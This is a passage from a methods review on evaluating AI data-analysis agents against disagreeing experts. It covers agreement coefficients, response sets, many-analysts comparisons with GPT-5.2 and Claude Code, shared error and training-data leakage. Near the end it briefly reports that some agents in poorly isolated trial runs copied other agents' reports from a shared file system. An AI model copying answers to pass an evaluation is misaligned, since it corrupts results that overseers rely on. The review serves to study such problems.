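The *prevalence problem* arises when one answer dominates. Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each screen 100 analyses for major errors. Both pass 90, and each rejects 5 that the other passes, so they agree on 90%. But since each passes 95%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is −0.05. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used pairs of annotators to check a pipeline for collecting reports of AI harms, kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator had always chosen the dominant answer. Alpha has the same weakness, as *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) explains in an appendix.

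Many researchers therefore prefer *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same form but a different chance term. With two possible answers, this term is 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of one of them. The term shrinks as the answers become more lopsided. In the screening example, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is 0.89. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in video, uses AC1 because reviewers had marked most items acceptable, and reports a value of 0.879 with raw agreement of 91%.

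AC1 is more stable than kappa, but it isn't always the better choice. In the screening example, the judge and the expert never flagged the same analysis as faulty. If the judge's job is to catch faulty analyses, the kappa near zero describes its performance fairly and the AC1 of 0.89 is misleading. AC1 also rewards constant answers. If an expert calls 95 of 100 hypotheses supported, an agent that always says "supported" gets an AC1 of 0.95 and a kappa of 0. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than correcting kappa. An evaluator should probably report both, along with the raw counts for each answer.

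Agreement coefficients can also help an evaluator choose a metric. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, had people answer five yes-or-no questions about each of 300 TikTok posts, and calculated alpha for each question. Alpha reached 0.667, a threshold Krippendorff suggested, for whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned the German state of Saxony (0.74). On these two questions, Ruiz and colleagues scored models against the majority answer. For the other three, including whether a post was intolerant (0.48), they used Jensen–Shannon divergence and the *Brier score*, here the squared difference between the model's probability and the share of people who said yes.

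The two kinds of metric ranked the models differently. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, one of six open models from 2025 in the test, did much worse than the 72B version on the agreed questions but had the best Brier score of all six on intolerance (0.12, against 0.20 for the 72B model). Ruiz and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), which all six models had undergone, may make some models too confident on disputed questions. The 7B model may instead have scored well because it tended to answer no, since it missed more of the true positives than any other model on both agreed questions. If the annotators seldom called a post intolerant, that tendency alone would give a good Brier score.

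### Which answers a rater would accept

All these metrics take one answer from each expert. But an expert who answers "supported" may also think that "not supported" is a reasonable conclusion from the same data. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish disagreement between raters from *rating indeterminacy*, in which a single rater can find more than one answer correct. A *forced choice*, which makes the rater pick one answer, hides this indeterminacy. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which contains all the answers the rater finds reasonable.

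Three quite different panels could produce the same 6–4 split:

| | Accept only "supported" | Accept only "not supported" | Accept both | "Supported" is acceptable to | "Not supported" is acceptable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Panel B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Panel C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

*All figures in this table are invented. In panel B, the four experts who accept both verdicts split evenly when they have to choose; in panel C, six of the ten choose "supported".*

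An agent that answers "not supported" contradicts six experts in panel A and none in panel C. Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot tell from forced choices which panel they have, however many experts take part, unless the task is *fully specified*. This means that raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right. The evaluator could add a third option, "either verdict is defensible", and tell experts to use it whenever they would accept both.

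With response sets, the evaluator can score the agent by whether enough experts accept its verdict, though how many are enough is a matter of judgment. In panel B, both verdicts pass if the threshold is 50% of the experts, but only "supported" passes if it is 70%. An LLM judge can give response sets too. The evaluator can then compare the share of human raters who accept each answer with the share of the judge's runs that accept it. Guerdan and colleagues use the mean squared difference between those shares.

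Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the choice of metric matters when selecting a judge. Their 11 rating tasks covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. For each of many metrics, they took the top-ranked judge and checked how well it did a practical job, such as deciding which outputs to filter out. The worst case was toxicity, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight on forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Yet Mistral Small's filtering decisions best matched the human response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine LLMs, they put the largest loss from the usual validation at 31%, compared with 34% in an early draft.

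Those losses depend on assumed human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues modelled the response sets by varying the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They based the range of values on the LLM judges' own behaviour. On one task, rating how fluent a summary was, the probability ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. When they assumed a low probability for human raters, the best forced-choice metrics did nearly as well as response sets. The 31% is therefore a worst case under plausible assumptions, and researchers still need to measure how often human raters would accept a second answer.

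Response sets also take more effort from raters. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to recover most of the benefit. When an evaluator has only forced choices, they recommend comparing distributions, and they found that Kullback–Leibler divergence often worked best for this. Their method requires a fixed list of answers, so it works for verdicts and pass-or-fail grades but not for numerical estimates.

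### When experts score no better than chance

Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to tell a good agent from a bad one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a biased coin. If an expert gives the majority answer with probability *p*, an independent expert's expected accuracy against the majority label is also *p*. With two possible answers, a random labeller's expected accuracy is 0.5, so the gap between the expert and the random labeller is 0.4 at *p* = 0.9 and disappears as *p* approaches 0.5. On 100 questions with *p* = 0.6, an expert has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50 but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more.

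The test used CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Five radiologists labeled 500 images by majority vote, and three others served as the human comparison. The table gives accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Split among the five radiologists | Images | Gemini 3 preview | GPT-5.1 | Other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 62% | 60% | 67% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 77% | 76% | 90% |
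| 5–0 | 345 | 72% | 72% | 98% |

The two models, which newer ones have since replaced, were 5 to 7 points behind the human readers on the images that the five radiologists disagreed on most, and 26 points behind on those they agreed on unanimously. A benchmark consisting mostly of images the radiologists disagreed on would have made the models look almost expert.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, with the number of items and the share of positive cases at each level, and giving the most weight to results where experts agree. The share of positives matters because small groups can mislead. In identifying enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 0.02 overall on F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms) but by 0.35 on the images with unanimous labels. Only about six of those 162 images were positive,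 so a few errors could account for much of the gap.

With few raters, the groups are unreliable. Suppose 80% of all radiologists would give the same answer for an image. A panel of five will be unanimous about a third of the time and will split 3–2 about a quarter of the time. The same image can therefore be placed in the most certain group or the least certain one by chance.

Elangovan and colleagues argue that soft labels don't solve the problem, and that an expert can do no better than chance under any metric if the ground truth varies enough. Their argument is convincing when experts split evenly on every question, but less so for a mixed set, where an agent that can tell contested questions from settled ones will match the experts' distributions better than random guessing does. They also say that more work is needed to explain in theory why agreement coefficients have the same problem.

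Separating the groups has a drawback for AI analysts, because the contested questions are often the ones researchers most want answered. Kang and Mussmann's *normalized excess cost* keeps all the questions in a single score but gives contested ones less weight. It weights each error by the margin of the expert vote, calculated as the absolute value of log((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)), and divides the total by the score for getting everything wrong. An error has a weight of 0.34 after a 6–4 vote and 2.40 after a 10–0 vote, so contradicting a unanimous panel counts about seven times as much. On a large set of online comments rated for toxicity, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalized excess cost of 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments that had divided the raters.

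### Rankings that depend on who the raters were

Evaluators often want to rank several agents, but rankings based on majority labels can be fragile. If one expert in a 5–4 majority changes sides, the answer counted as correct flips, and agents with similar scores may swap places. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to reduce this fragility. It defines a ranking's stability as the average rank correlation (Kendall's *τ*) between the ranking from all the raters and the ranking from a random subset of them. Stability is 1 if the choice of raters never changes the ranking.

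The method assumes that each item, such as one agent's answer to one question, has a true level of correctness that nobody observes. It estimates how often each rater reports each level for each possible true level, which distinguishes strict raters from lenient or careless ones. It then uses these estimates and all the ratings to calculate the probability that each level is the true one, and gives the agent the expected credit. The older Dawid–Skene method estimates the same probabilities, but the version tested here keeps only the most likely level.

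Suppose six of ten reviewers mark an agent's analysis correct and four mark it incorrect. Majority voting gives the analysis full credit. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the analysis is correct are (0.7/0.3)² to 1, and the expected credit is 0.84. If instead the four dissenters are right 90% of the time and the other six only 60%, the expected credit falls below 0.01.

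In MT-Bench, 65 people compared answers from six language models from 2023 or earlier, and only 16.6% of the items had unanimous ratings. When Bonagiri and colleagues varied the set of raters, a model's rank had an average standard deviation of 0.26 under majority voting, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. With all the raters included, no model changed rank. On two datasets with more agreement, each with only two systems to rank, the ranks did not change under any of the three methods. On a small medical dataset with two raters, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority voting (0.59 against 0.50). In simulations, STABLEVAL usually had a smaller score error than majority voting, but a larger one with three ratings per item.

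The gains are real but small, and a stable ranking isn't necessarily accurate; ranking analysts alphabetically, for example, would be perfectly stable. STABLEVAL also assumes a single true level, which fits badly when several verdicts are defensible. If 100 reviewers who are each right 70% of the time split 60–40, the model gives the majority verdict a probability close to 1, although the profession is as divided as before. STABLEVAL is therefore better suited to questions such as whether an analyst counted the same children twice than to whether the reading programme's results support the hypothesis.

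### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why expert graders disagree, using HealthBench data in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on whether an AI response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the grades and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement and differences in quality that the physicians agreed on, because the statistical model had no separate term for the response. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the agreed differences make up over a quarter of the 81.8%. The 2.4% is more informative because it shows that few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. Correcting for each rater's general strictness, one of the things STABLEVAL does, would therefore probably change little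 here. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

In the same data, measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of coefficient. Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time, and 77% of all grades were passes. These two figures give about 0.38 for a coefficient like Krippendorff's alpha, well below the 0.667 threshold, and about 0.66 for AC1.

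A separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the question for a subset of 8,526 cases. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Where the medicine was uncertain but the question was complete, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how to grade an answer to a question that medicine hasn't settled, as long as the question is clear and complete. This fits the evidence that vague questions cause some of the disagreement among human data analysts. However, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the questions were clearer.

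Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't measure this inconsistency directly. Because 94% of cases had exactly two graders, nearly every disagreement was a 1–1 tie, with no majority to score against. A 50/50 soft label from two people is weak evidence of what physicians in general think.

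### Choosing a metric

Agreement with the majority measures whether an agent gives the verdict that most experts would give. It is a reasonable metric for an agent that screens analyses for clear errors, where a large majority of experts should agree on most questions. The score means little unless it is compared with the scores of an expert whose own vote is excluded from the majority count and of an agent that always gives the most common answer.

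Distance from the experts' distribution measures whether an agent's output reflects how divided the experts are, which can help a reader decide how far to trust a verdict. Evaluators should calculate it from a probability that the agent states or from many runs, using questions that differ in how contested they are. If they calculate it from one verdict in one run, they will penalize every agent that commits to an answer, even though each expert did the same.

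An evaluator of AI analysts usually needs to know whether an agent's verdict is among the acceptable ones, and only response sets or a fully specified task can establish that. Most of the many-analysts studies recorded one conclusion per team, which is a forced choice. In the football study, nobody knows how many of the nine teams that found no significant effect would have accepted the other conclusion. To reuse such a study as a test, an evaluator would have to ask some of the analysts which conclusions they would accept. Even then, an agent can reach an acceptable verdict by chance, so the evaluator also needs to check the estimate behind the verdict and the work that produced the estimate.

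## Comparing AI results with the spread of expert results

When many expert teams have already estimated something from the same data, an evaluator can give an AI analyst the same task, run it many times and compare the two sets of estimates. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answer. One run isn't enough because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different code and a different estimate.

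### Comparing two distributions

Two sets of estimates can differ in location (where the middle is), spread, and tails (how far out the extreme estimates lie). Suppose 20 expert teams produce estimates for the reading programme spaced evenly between 1.5 and 3.5 points, and 20 runs of an agent produce estimates spaced evenly between 2.4 and 2.6. Both medians are 2.5, but the experts' range is ten times as wide.

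The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the share of each set that lies below each value and takes the largest gap. In this example, 45% of the experts' estimates lie below 2.4 and none of the agent's do, which gives a distance of 0.45. The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that don't overlap. The *Anderson–Darling test* adds up the squared gaps at all values, with extra weight on the tails. Its statistic has no upper limit and tends to grow with the number of estimates, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference.

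A significant result on either test means that the two sets probably come from different distributions. It doesn't show whether they differ in location, spread or tails, and with enough estimates even a trivial difference is significant. An evaluator therefore needs the medians and ranges as well.

### GPT-5.2 and 164 finance teams

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) repeated the finance study of nonstandard errors with 158 runs of a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. Their agreement with the exchange barred them from giving the trading data to an outside model, so GPT-5.2 got the human teams' instructions and a description of the data, and wrote code that ran on the researchers' own system. If the code failed, the model got the error message and tried again. Unlike the human teams and most AI analysts, it never saw the data itself.

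| Yearly change in | Median | Interquartile range | 10th to 90th percentile | Anderson–Darling statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | 7.5 / 27.3 | 11.6 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | 25.7 / 28.4 | 0.9 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 3.7 | 73.5 |
| Realised bid-ask spread on clients' orders | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 16.2 / 27.1 | 5.4 |
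| Market orders as a share of clients' orders | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 120.2 / 2.5 | 52.0 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 248.5 | 14.2 |

*In each pair, the figure for GPT-5.2 comes before the figure for the human teams. The Anderson–Darling statistic is significant at the 1% level for every trend except the realised spread.*

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's estimates are generally less spread out than the human ones and, on the more complex questions, centred on different values. However, the model's interquartile range is narrower on only three of the six trends. Its range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is narrower on five, so the difference in spread is mostly in the tails.

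The shift in location is modest compared with how much the teams disagree. On all four complex questions, the model's median falls inside the middle half of the human estimates, so a typical run would look like the work of an ordinary team. On the two simple questions, which concern clients' share of volume and their use of market orders, the model's median falls just outside the middle half because the teams nearly agreed. For clients' share of volume, the middle half of the teams reported a yearly fall of between 2.4% and 3.5%, and the model's median was 3.7%. Almost all the runs gave that same figure, which is why this trend has the largest Anderson–Darling statistic despite the small gap.

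### Tracing the gap to particular choices

To find out which choices separate the runs from the teams, Huang and colleagues placed every analysis on a common grid of specifications from the original study. For market efficiency, the grid has seven forks and 1,440 combinations of choices. The teams had described their choices in a survey, and a separate GPT-5.2 process read each run's code and listed its choices. Huang and colleagues then matched each analysis to the nearest combination on the grid and assigned it that combination's estimate.

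On the grid, the model's estimates have a narrower spread than the human ones for all six trends. In a tenth of the runs, the estimated growth in market orders had been 120% a year or more, but on the grid none of the runs shows any growth, so the listed choices can't explain those estimates. The cause may well be mistakes in code that the model wrote without seeing the data.

Analysis choices varied little across the runs. On market efficiency, all 158 runs fitted a straight line through the yearly, monthly or daily values, while 58% of the teams averaged relative changes from one period to the next. No run trimmed or capped outliers, which 34% of the teams did, and none dropped the opening and closing periods of the trading day, which 24% did. Only 1% of the runs used daily values, compared with 32% of the teams. Three other OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) made similar choices.

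A choice can explain the gap only if it moves the estimates and the model makes it more or less often than people do. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on the estimates with *quantile regression*. Ordinary regression describes how the average of an outcome changes with some characteristic, and quantile regression does the same for the median or any other quantile. For each option they fitted

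*Q*(*τ*) = *α*(*τ*) + *β*(*τ*)*D*,

where *D* is 1 for analyses that took the option and 0 for the rest, and *Q*(*τ*) is the chosen quantile of the estimates. With *τ* = 0.5, *β* is the difference between the two groups' medians. They then multiplied *β* by the difference between the share of runs and the share of teams that took the option.

On market efficiency, analyses with a straight-line trend have a median 2.22 points higher than the others, and the option is 64 percentage points more common among the runs. The product of these two differences is 1.42. The same product is 1.64 for averaging relative changes, a trend option the runs avoided, and below 0.5 for every option at the other forks. The choice of trend model is therefore the main reason the model's estimates sit higher on the grid. The difference in spread comes from the use of daily values, which barely changes the median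 but lowers the 25th percentile by about 1,560 points. The runs almost never used daily values.

The method takes one option at a time, although choices come in bundles, so the products rank possible causes but don't prove them. They also explain the gap on the grid, which differs from the gap in the reported results. For market efficiency, the two medians on the grid are 3.5 and −4.8, much further apart than the reported −0.2 and −1.1.

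### Deviation and error

Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a systematic deviation from the distribution of human results, because they take human results to reflect accepted practice. They add that some human decisions are debatable, and they take no position on whether a given deviation is right or wrong.

One of the paper's own cases shows why the caveat matters. Many of the human teams' most extreme estimates come from averaging daily relative changes, a method that can badly distort a yearly trend. GPT-5.2 avoided this method, so its distribution lacks the long tail that the method produces. Under the definition, that difference is an AI error, although most researchers would welcome it. An agent that copied the teams' habits, including this one, would match their results more closely but produce worse analyses.

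Restricting the comparison to the best human analysts might help. Huang and colleagues kept only the teams in the top quarter for credentials, reproducible code and peer ratings, and found that their medians were close to those of all the teams. Only eight teams qualified, so this is weak evidence that quality makes no difference.

"Deviation" would have been a safer word than "error". If an agent's results deviate from those of experts, the evaluator has a reason to find the choice that caused the deviation and judge it on its merits.

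### One hundred and fifty agents and one ambiguous word

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, ran a similar experiment in March 2026 with agents that could explore the data. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every trade and quote for a large American share fund from 2015 to 2024, about seven billion rows. A hundred agents used Sonnet 4.6 and fifty used Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated six yearly trends on its own, revised its report after written comments from two AI reviewers, and revised it again after seeing the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the original finance study took an estimated 27 years of human work.

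| Yearly trend in | Interquartile range, working alone | After peer review | After the top five reports | Fork that explains most of the initial variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | Absolute or signed values (17%) |
| Quoted bid-ask spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Logarithms or levels (88%) |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | How to weight trades (14%) |
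| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Logarithms or levels (21%) |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | Type of measure (62%) |

*Ranges are in percent per year.*

One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6.1% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both results are correct because the fund's share price roughly doubled over the period. Within each group the agents nearly agreed, with interquartile ranges of 0.25 and 0.11. Almost all of the spread comes from the two readings of "volume". This is therefore a disagreement about the estimand, which the evaluator could remove by specifying dollars or shares.

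The two models also tended to choose different measures. On market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured autocorrelation (how well one price change predicts the next), while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter intervals. The spread of results from a group of agents therefore depends on which models the organiser includes. Bertran and colleagues also found that changing either the model or the persona in the prompt shifted the distribution of results, even among analyses that their LLM judge had approved.

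Gao and Xiao's agents, however, were as uniform as GPT-5.2 in how they estimated a trend. All 150 regressed their measure on time, and none averaged relative changes. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they asked for an average change per year and included a sample answer with a standard error.

Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread among agents could serve as a lower bound on the spread among human researchers. Agents share most of their training, so if even they disagree about an analytical choice, people presumably would too. This is plausible for ambiguities like the one about volume, but it isn't a safe general rule. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the agents' interquartile range for market orders was about five times the human one. Agents can make mistakes that people don't and choose options that no human team chose.

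### Peer review and imitation

AI peer review left the spread almost unchanged, even though many agents responded to it. Between the initial reports and the revisions, 42% of the agents changed the name of a measure and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point. But the comments differed from agent to agent, and on the questions most open to interpretation, about as many agents moved away from the median as towards it.

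The top five reports had much more effect, because every agent saw the same five. Four of them measured price impact trade by trade, and the share of agents that did so rose from 56% to 99%. The spread of results fell by 80% for price impact, 98% for the quoted spread and 43% for the realised spread.

Two of the five reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the ninety agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the sixty that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure, and the interquartile range did not change. The switches are hard to explain except as imitation. The reports increased the disagreement on market efficiency. Most agents that had measured autocorrelation switched to a variance ratio, but some used its absolute deviation from 1, which showed almost no trend, while others kept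 the sign and found a rise of about 5.5% a year.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) also attributes the convergence largely to imitation. The agents may also have picked up the preferences of the AI reviewers that chose the reports they read. Some of the convergence among the human finance teams may also have come from deference. If an evaluator lets agents read one another's work before comparing them with experts, the narrower range of results is weak evidence about the quality of their analysis.

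### Why one study found wide diversity

Alizadeh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how much AI analyses vary. In June 2026 they ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5. They had each agent do the immigration task twenty times with a neutral prompt (they also tried biased ones) and compared the results with those of twenty randomly chosen human teams.

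| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from 20 teams or runs | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significant and negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant and positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Median similarity between two specifications | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

*The percentages give each team or run equal weight.*

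The last row shows the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of choices that two specifications share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 possible choices. They conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. This is true of the number of specifications, but by Jaccard similarity, Claude Code's specifications were about as varied as the human ones, and Codex's were much less varied.

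The agents' estimates were fairly close to the human ones. Claude Code's Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the human teams ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 across six social policies and a combined scale. Both agents differed significantly from the teams on the combined scale, perhaps because the agents built it more uniformly. The significance levels are rough, since estimates from the same run are not independent. The table also shows that Claude Code almost never found a significant positive effect while the human teams often did, a difference that the phrase "broadly aligned" hides.

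Much of the contrast with the finance studies comes from what the researchers counted. In the finance studies, each run gave one estimate per question. In the immigration study, the prompt required every run to cover six policies, plan sensitivity analyses and report the effects of both the number of immigrants and the rate of arrival. A run of Claude Code produced 53 estimates on average, so a set of runs can contain many different specifications even if the runs are nearly identical.

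The runs do appear to have resembled one another. Both agents planned between 14 and 21 combinations of policy and immigration measure in every run, while the human teams planned between 4 and 21. All forty of the agents' plans compared alternative sources of immigration data, which no human plan did. Each run also gave one verdict, and 35 of the forty verdicts were that the data did not support the hypothesis. A fairer comparison with the finance studies would take one preferred estimate from each run and measure the spread of those estimates.

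The prompt probably also mattered. It included an earlier study's finding of no general effect and the question of whether that finding was robust. This encourages agents to run many robustness checks around an estimate of zero. The human teams also knew about the earlier finding, because they had reproduced it.

Access to the data seems a less likely explanation, because Gao and Xiao's agents had that access and still all used the same kind of trend. The newer models may be more varied, but nobody has given them the finance tasks under the same conditions.

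Even in the immigration study, the agents skipped options that people used. Hungary and Latvia appear in 28% of the human specifications and in none of the agents'. In total, 32 choices that human teams made appear in neither agent's work. Conversely, Claude Code's preferred specification usually included both the number of immigrants and the rate of arrival as explanations in one model, which none of the 342 human specifications did. An evaluator who compared only the estimates would miss these differences.

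### How far repeated runs agree

A single agent can also give different results when it repeats a task that leaves little room for interpretation. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, to write code to analyse 3,718 records of government appointments in New Brunswick. The instructions specified every step, from merging the yearly files to a regression of the reappointment rate on the number of appointments. The study used two ways of prompting and up to four levels of *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Each combination was run ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

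The slopes differed in size and sign, and fell into clusters. Cui and Alexander trace the clusters to differences in data preparation, such as how the code sorted tied records and whether it kept rows with no organisation name or left out a file. Human economists using the same design also ended up with different samples. Setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee identical results. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few would have led a reader to report one. The models wrote their code in one go and could not inspect the output, so agents that can check their work may be more consistent.

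An AI agent's verdicts also vary between runs on the same data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports an experiment in which each agent analyzed the same samples of simulated financial data three times. Where returns were in fact unpredictable, all three conclusions matched for 80% of the samples with Opus, 85% with Sol, 70% with Terra and 45% with the older and smaller Qwen3-32B.

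Near-perfect agreement between runs can be misleading. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each selected the same genes from a dataset every time they received the same prompt, but small changes in the wording often produced a very different selection. An evaluator who repeats one prompt a hundred times would miss this sensitivity. Spreading the runs over several reasonable wordings of the question would be better.

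### Agreement and correctness

An agent's runs can cluster tightly around a wrong answer if they share the same error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied shared error using questions with known answers. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They split each answer's error into a part shared by all of that model's answers to the question and a part that varies from answer to answer.

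Averaging a model's answers removes only the part of the error that varies between them. For the typical model, the shared part made up 91% of the variance in errors. The average of *N* answers is as accurate as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the shared proportion. With *ρ* = 0.906, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Teams of thirty copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Three rounds of debate between copies cut their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

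These small models had at most 72 billion parameters and were guessing quantities rather than analysing data, so the shared proportion for a current AI analyst could be much lower. But the arithmetic applies to any agent, and to people as well. Researchers usually can't measure the shared error from many-analysts data because nobody knows the true effect. If most of the teams in a study make the same mistake and an agent makes it too, the distribution of the agent's results will match that of the teams' results.

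### Training-data leakage

An agent can also match the experts because it has read their results. *Leakage* occurs when information about the expected answer reaches the model during training or during the test. Leakage is a particular problem for this method because a dataset with a large human benchmark is nearly always the subject of a well-known paper. For example, a version of the finance study has been public since November 2021.

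Huang and colleagues checked for leakage by giving GPT-5.2 the first half of several paragraphs from that paper and asking for the rest. The model's continuations were quite different from the originals though, as the researchers acknowledge, a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. They also argue that any leakage would have pulled the model towards the human choices, so the true differences are, if anything, larger than the ones they found. That argument is sound for their study, but when a study finds that AI and human choices match, leakage makes the match less impressive.

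In the immigration study, the models are more likely to have already known the human results. The prompt stated that many teams were testing the same hypothesis, and it named the survey and the earlier null result. The agents could also search the web. A rule prohibited them from consulting published results, but the models may have seen those in training. That their estimates were close to the human ones is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it would be on a question with no published results.

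*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's results with both published results and human reanalyses. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, reanalysed published studies with access to the original papers. For 82 of these studies, human reanalyses were available from the 100-study project. The agent reached the original paper's conclusion in 95% of these cases and the human reanalysts in 83%. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the average of the human reanalyses. An evaluator would therefore rate the agent above the human reanalysts if the published results were the benchmark, but would find almost no relationship if the reanalyses were.

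Across all 169 studies with usable results, the agent recovered the published effect about as often when it saw only the abstract (22%) as when it saw the whole paper (24%), which is evidence against the obvious explanation that it followed the paper. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the structure of the data may lead the agent to much the same analysis either way. Prior exposure to the studies could have the same effect, but when the researchers asked the model to state each effect without the data, its ability to do so did not account for the results. They also found no signs of copying in its reasoning. As they point out, these checks don't rule out subtler help, such as knowing which kind of statistical model researchers usually fit to such data.

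Agents can also see one another's answers. In trial runs without proper isolation, Gao and Xiao's agents found other agents' reports on the shared file system, and some copied them. Copying would make the results more consistent than those of independent runs.

The best protection against an agent recalling published results is a new many-analysts study whose organisers keep the results private until the agents have finished, but such a study is expensive and works only once. A cheaper test is to alter a known dataset so that the published answer no longer follows from it. If the agent still reports that answer, its earlier match with the experts probably came from memory.

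## Grading an agent's decisions against expert-approved alternatives

An agent can match the experts' estimates despite making poor decisions, or reach unusual estimates through sound ones. Evaluators can instead grade the decisions themselves, a kind of *process-based grading*. Experts list the options they would accept at each decision point, and the evaluator checks whether the agent's choices are on the list. This can also expose what *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls silent failures, in which the code runs without an error message but produces a plausible wrong result.

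BLADE was the first full attempt to grade agents this way on open research questions.

### How BLADE's experts built the list

Gu and colleagues took 12 datasets and research questions from published papers, statistics textbooks and earlier studies of analytic choices. One is the football question about skin tone and red cards. Another asks whether people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names.

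Seven of the 11 experts were graduate students and the other four worked in finance or technology. All 11 first analysed the data independently and recorded every decision. GPT-4 then suggested further decisions, about 40 per expert for each dataset, to widen the range of options. The experts judged these suggestions and each other's decisions, then met to settle ambiguities. They unanimously approved fewer than a third of GPT-4's suggestions, and Gu and colleagues left many of the others off the list.

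The final list contains 536 decisions of three kinds:

- 118 *conceptual variables*, which are the ideas an analysis has to measure, such as a player's physique, along with their role as cause, outcome or control
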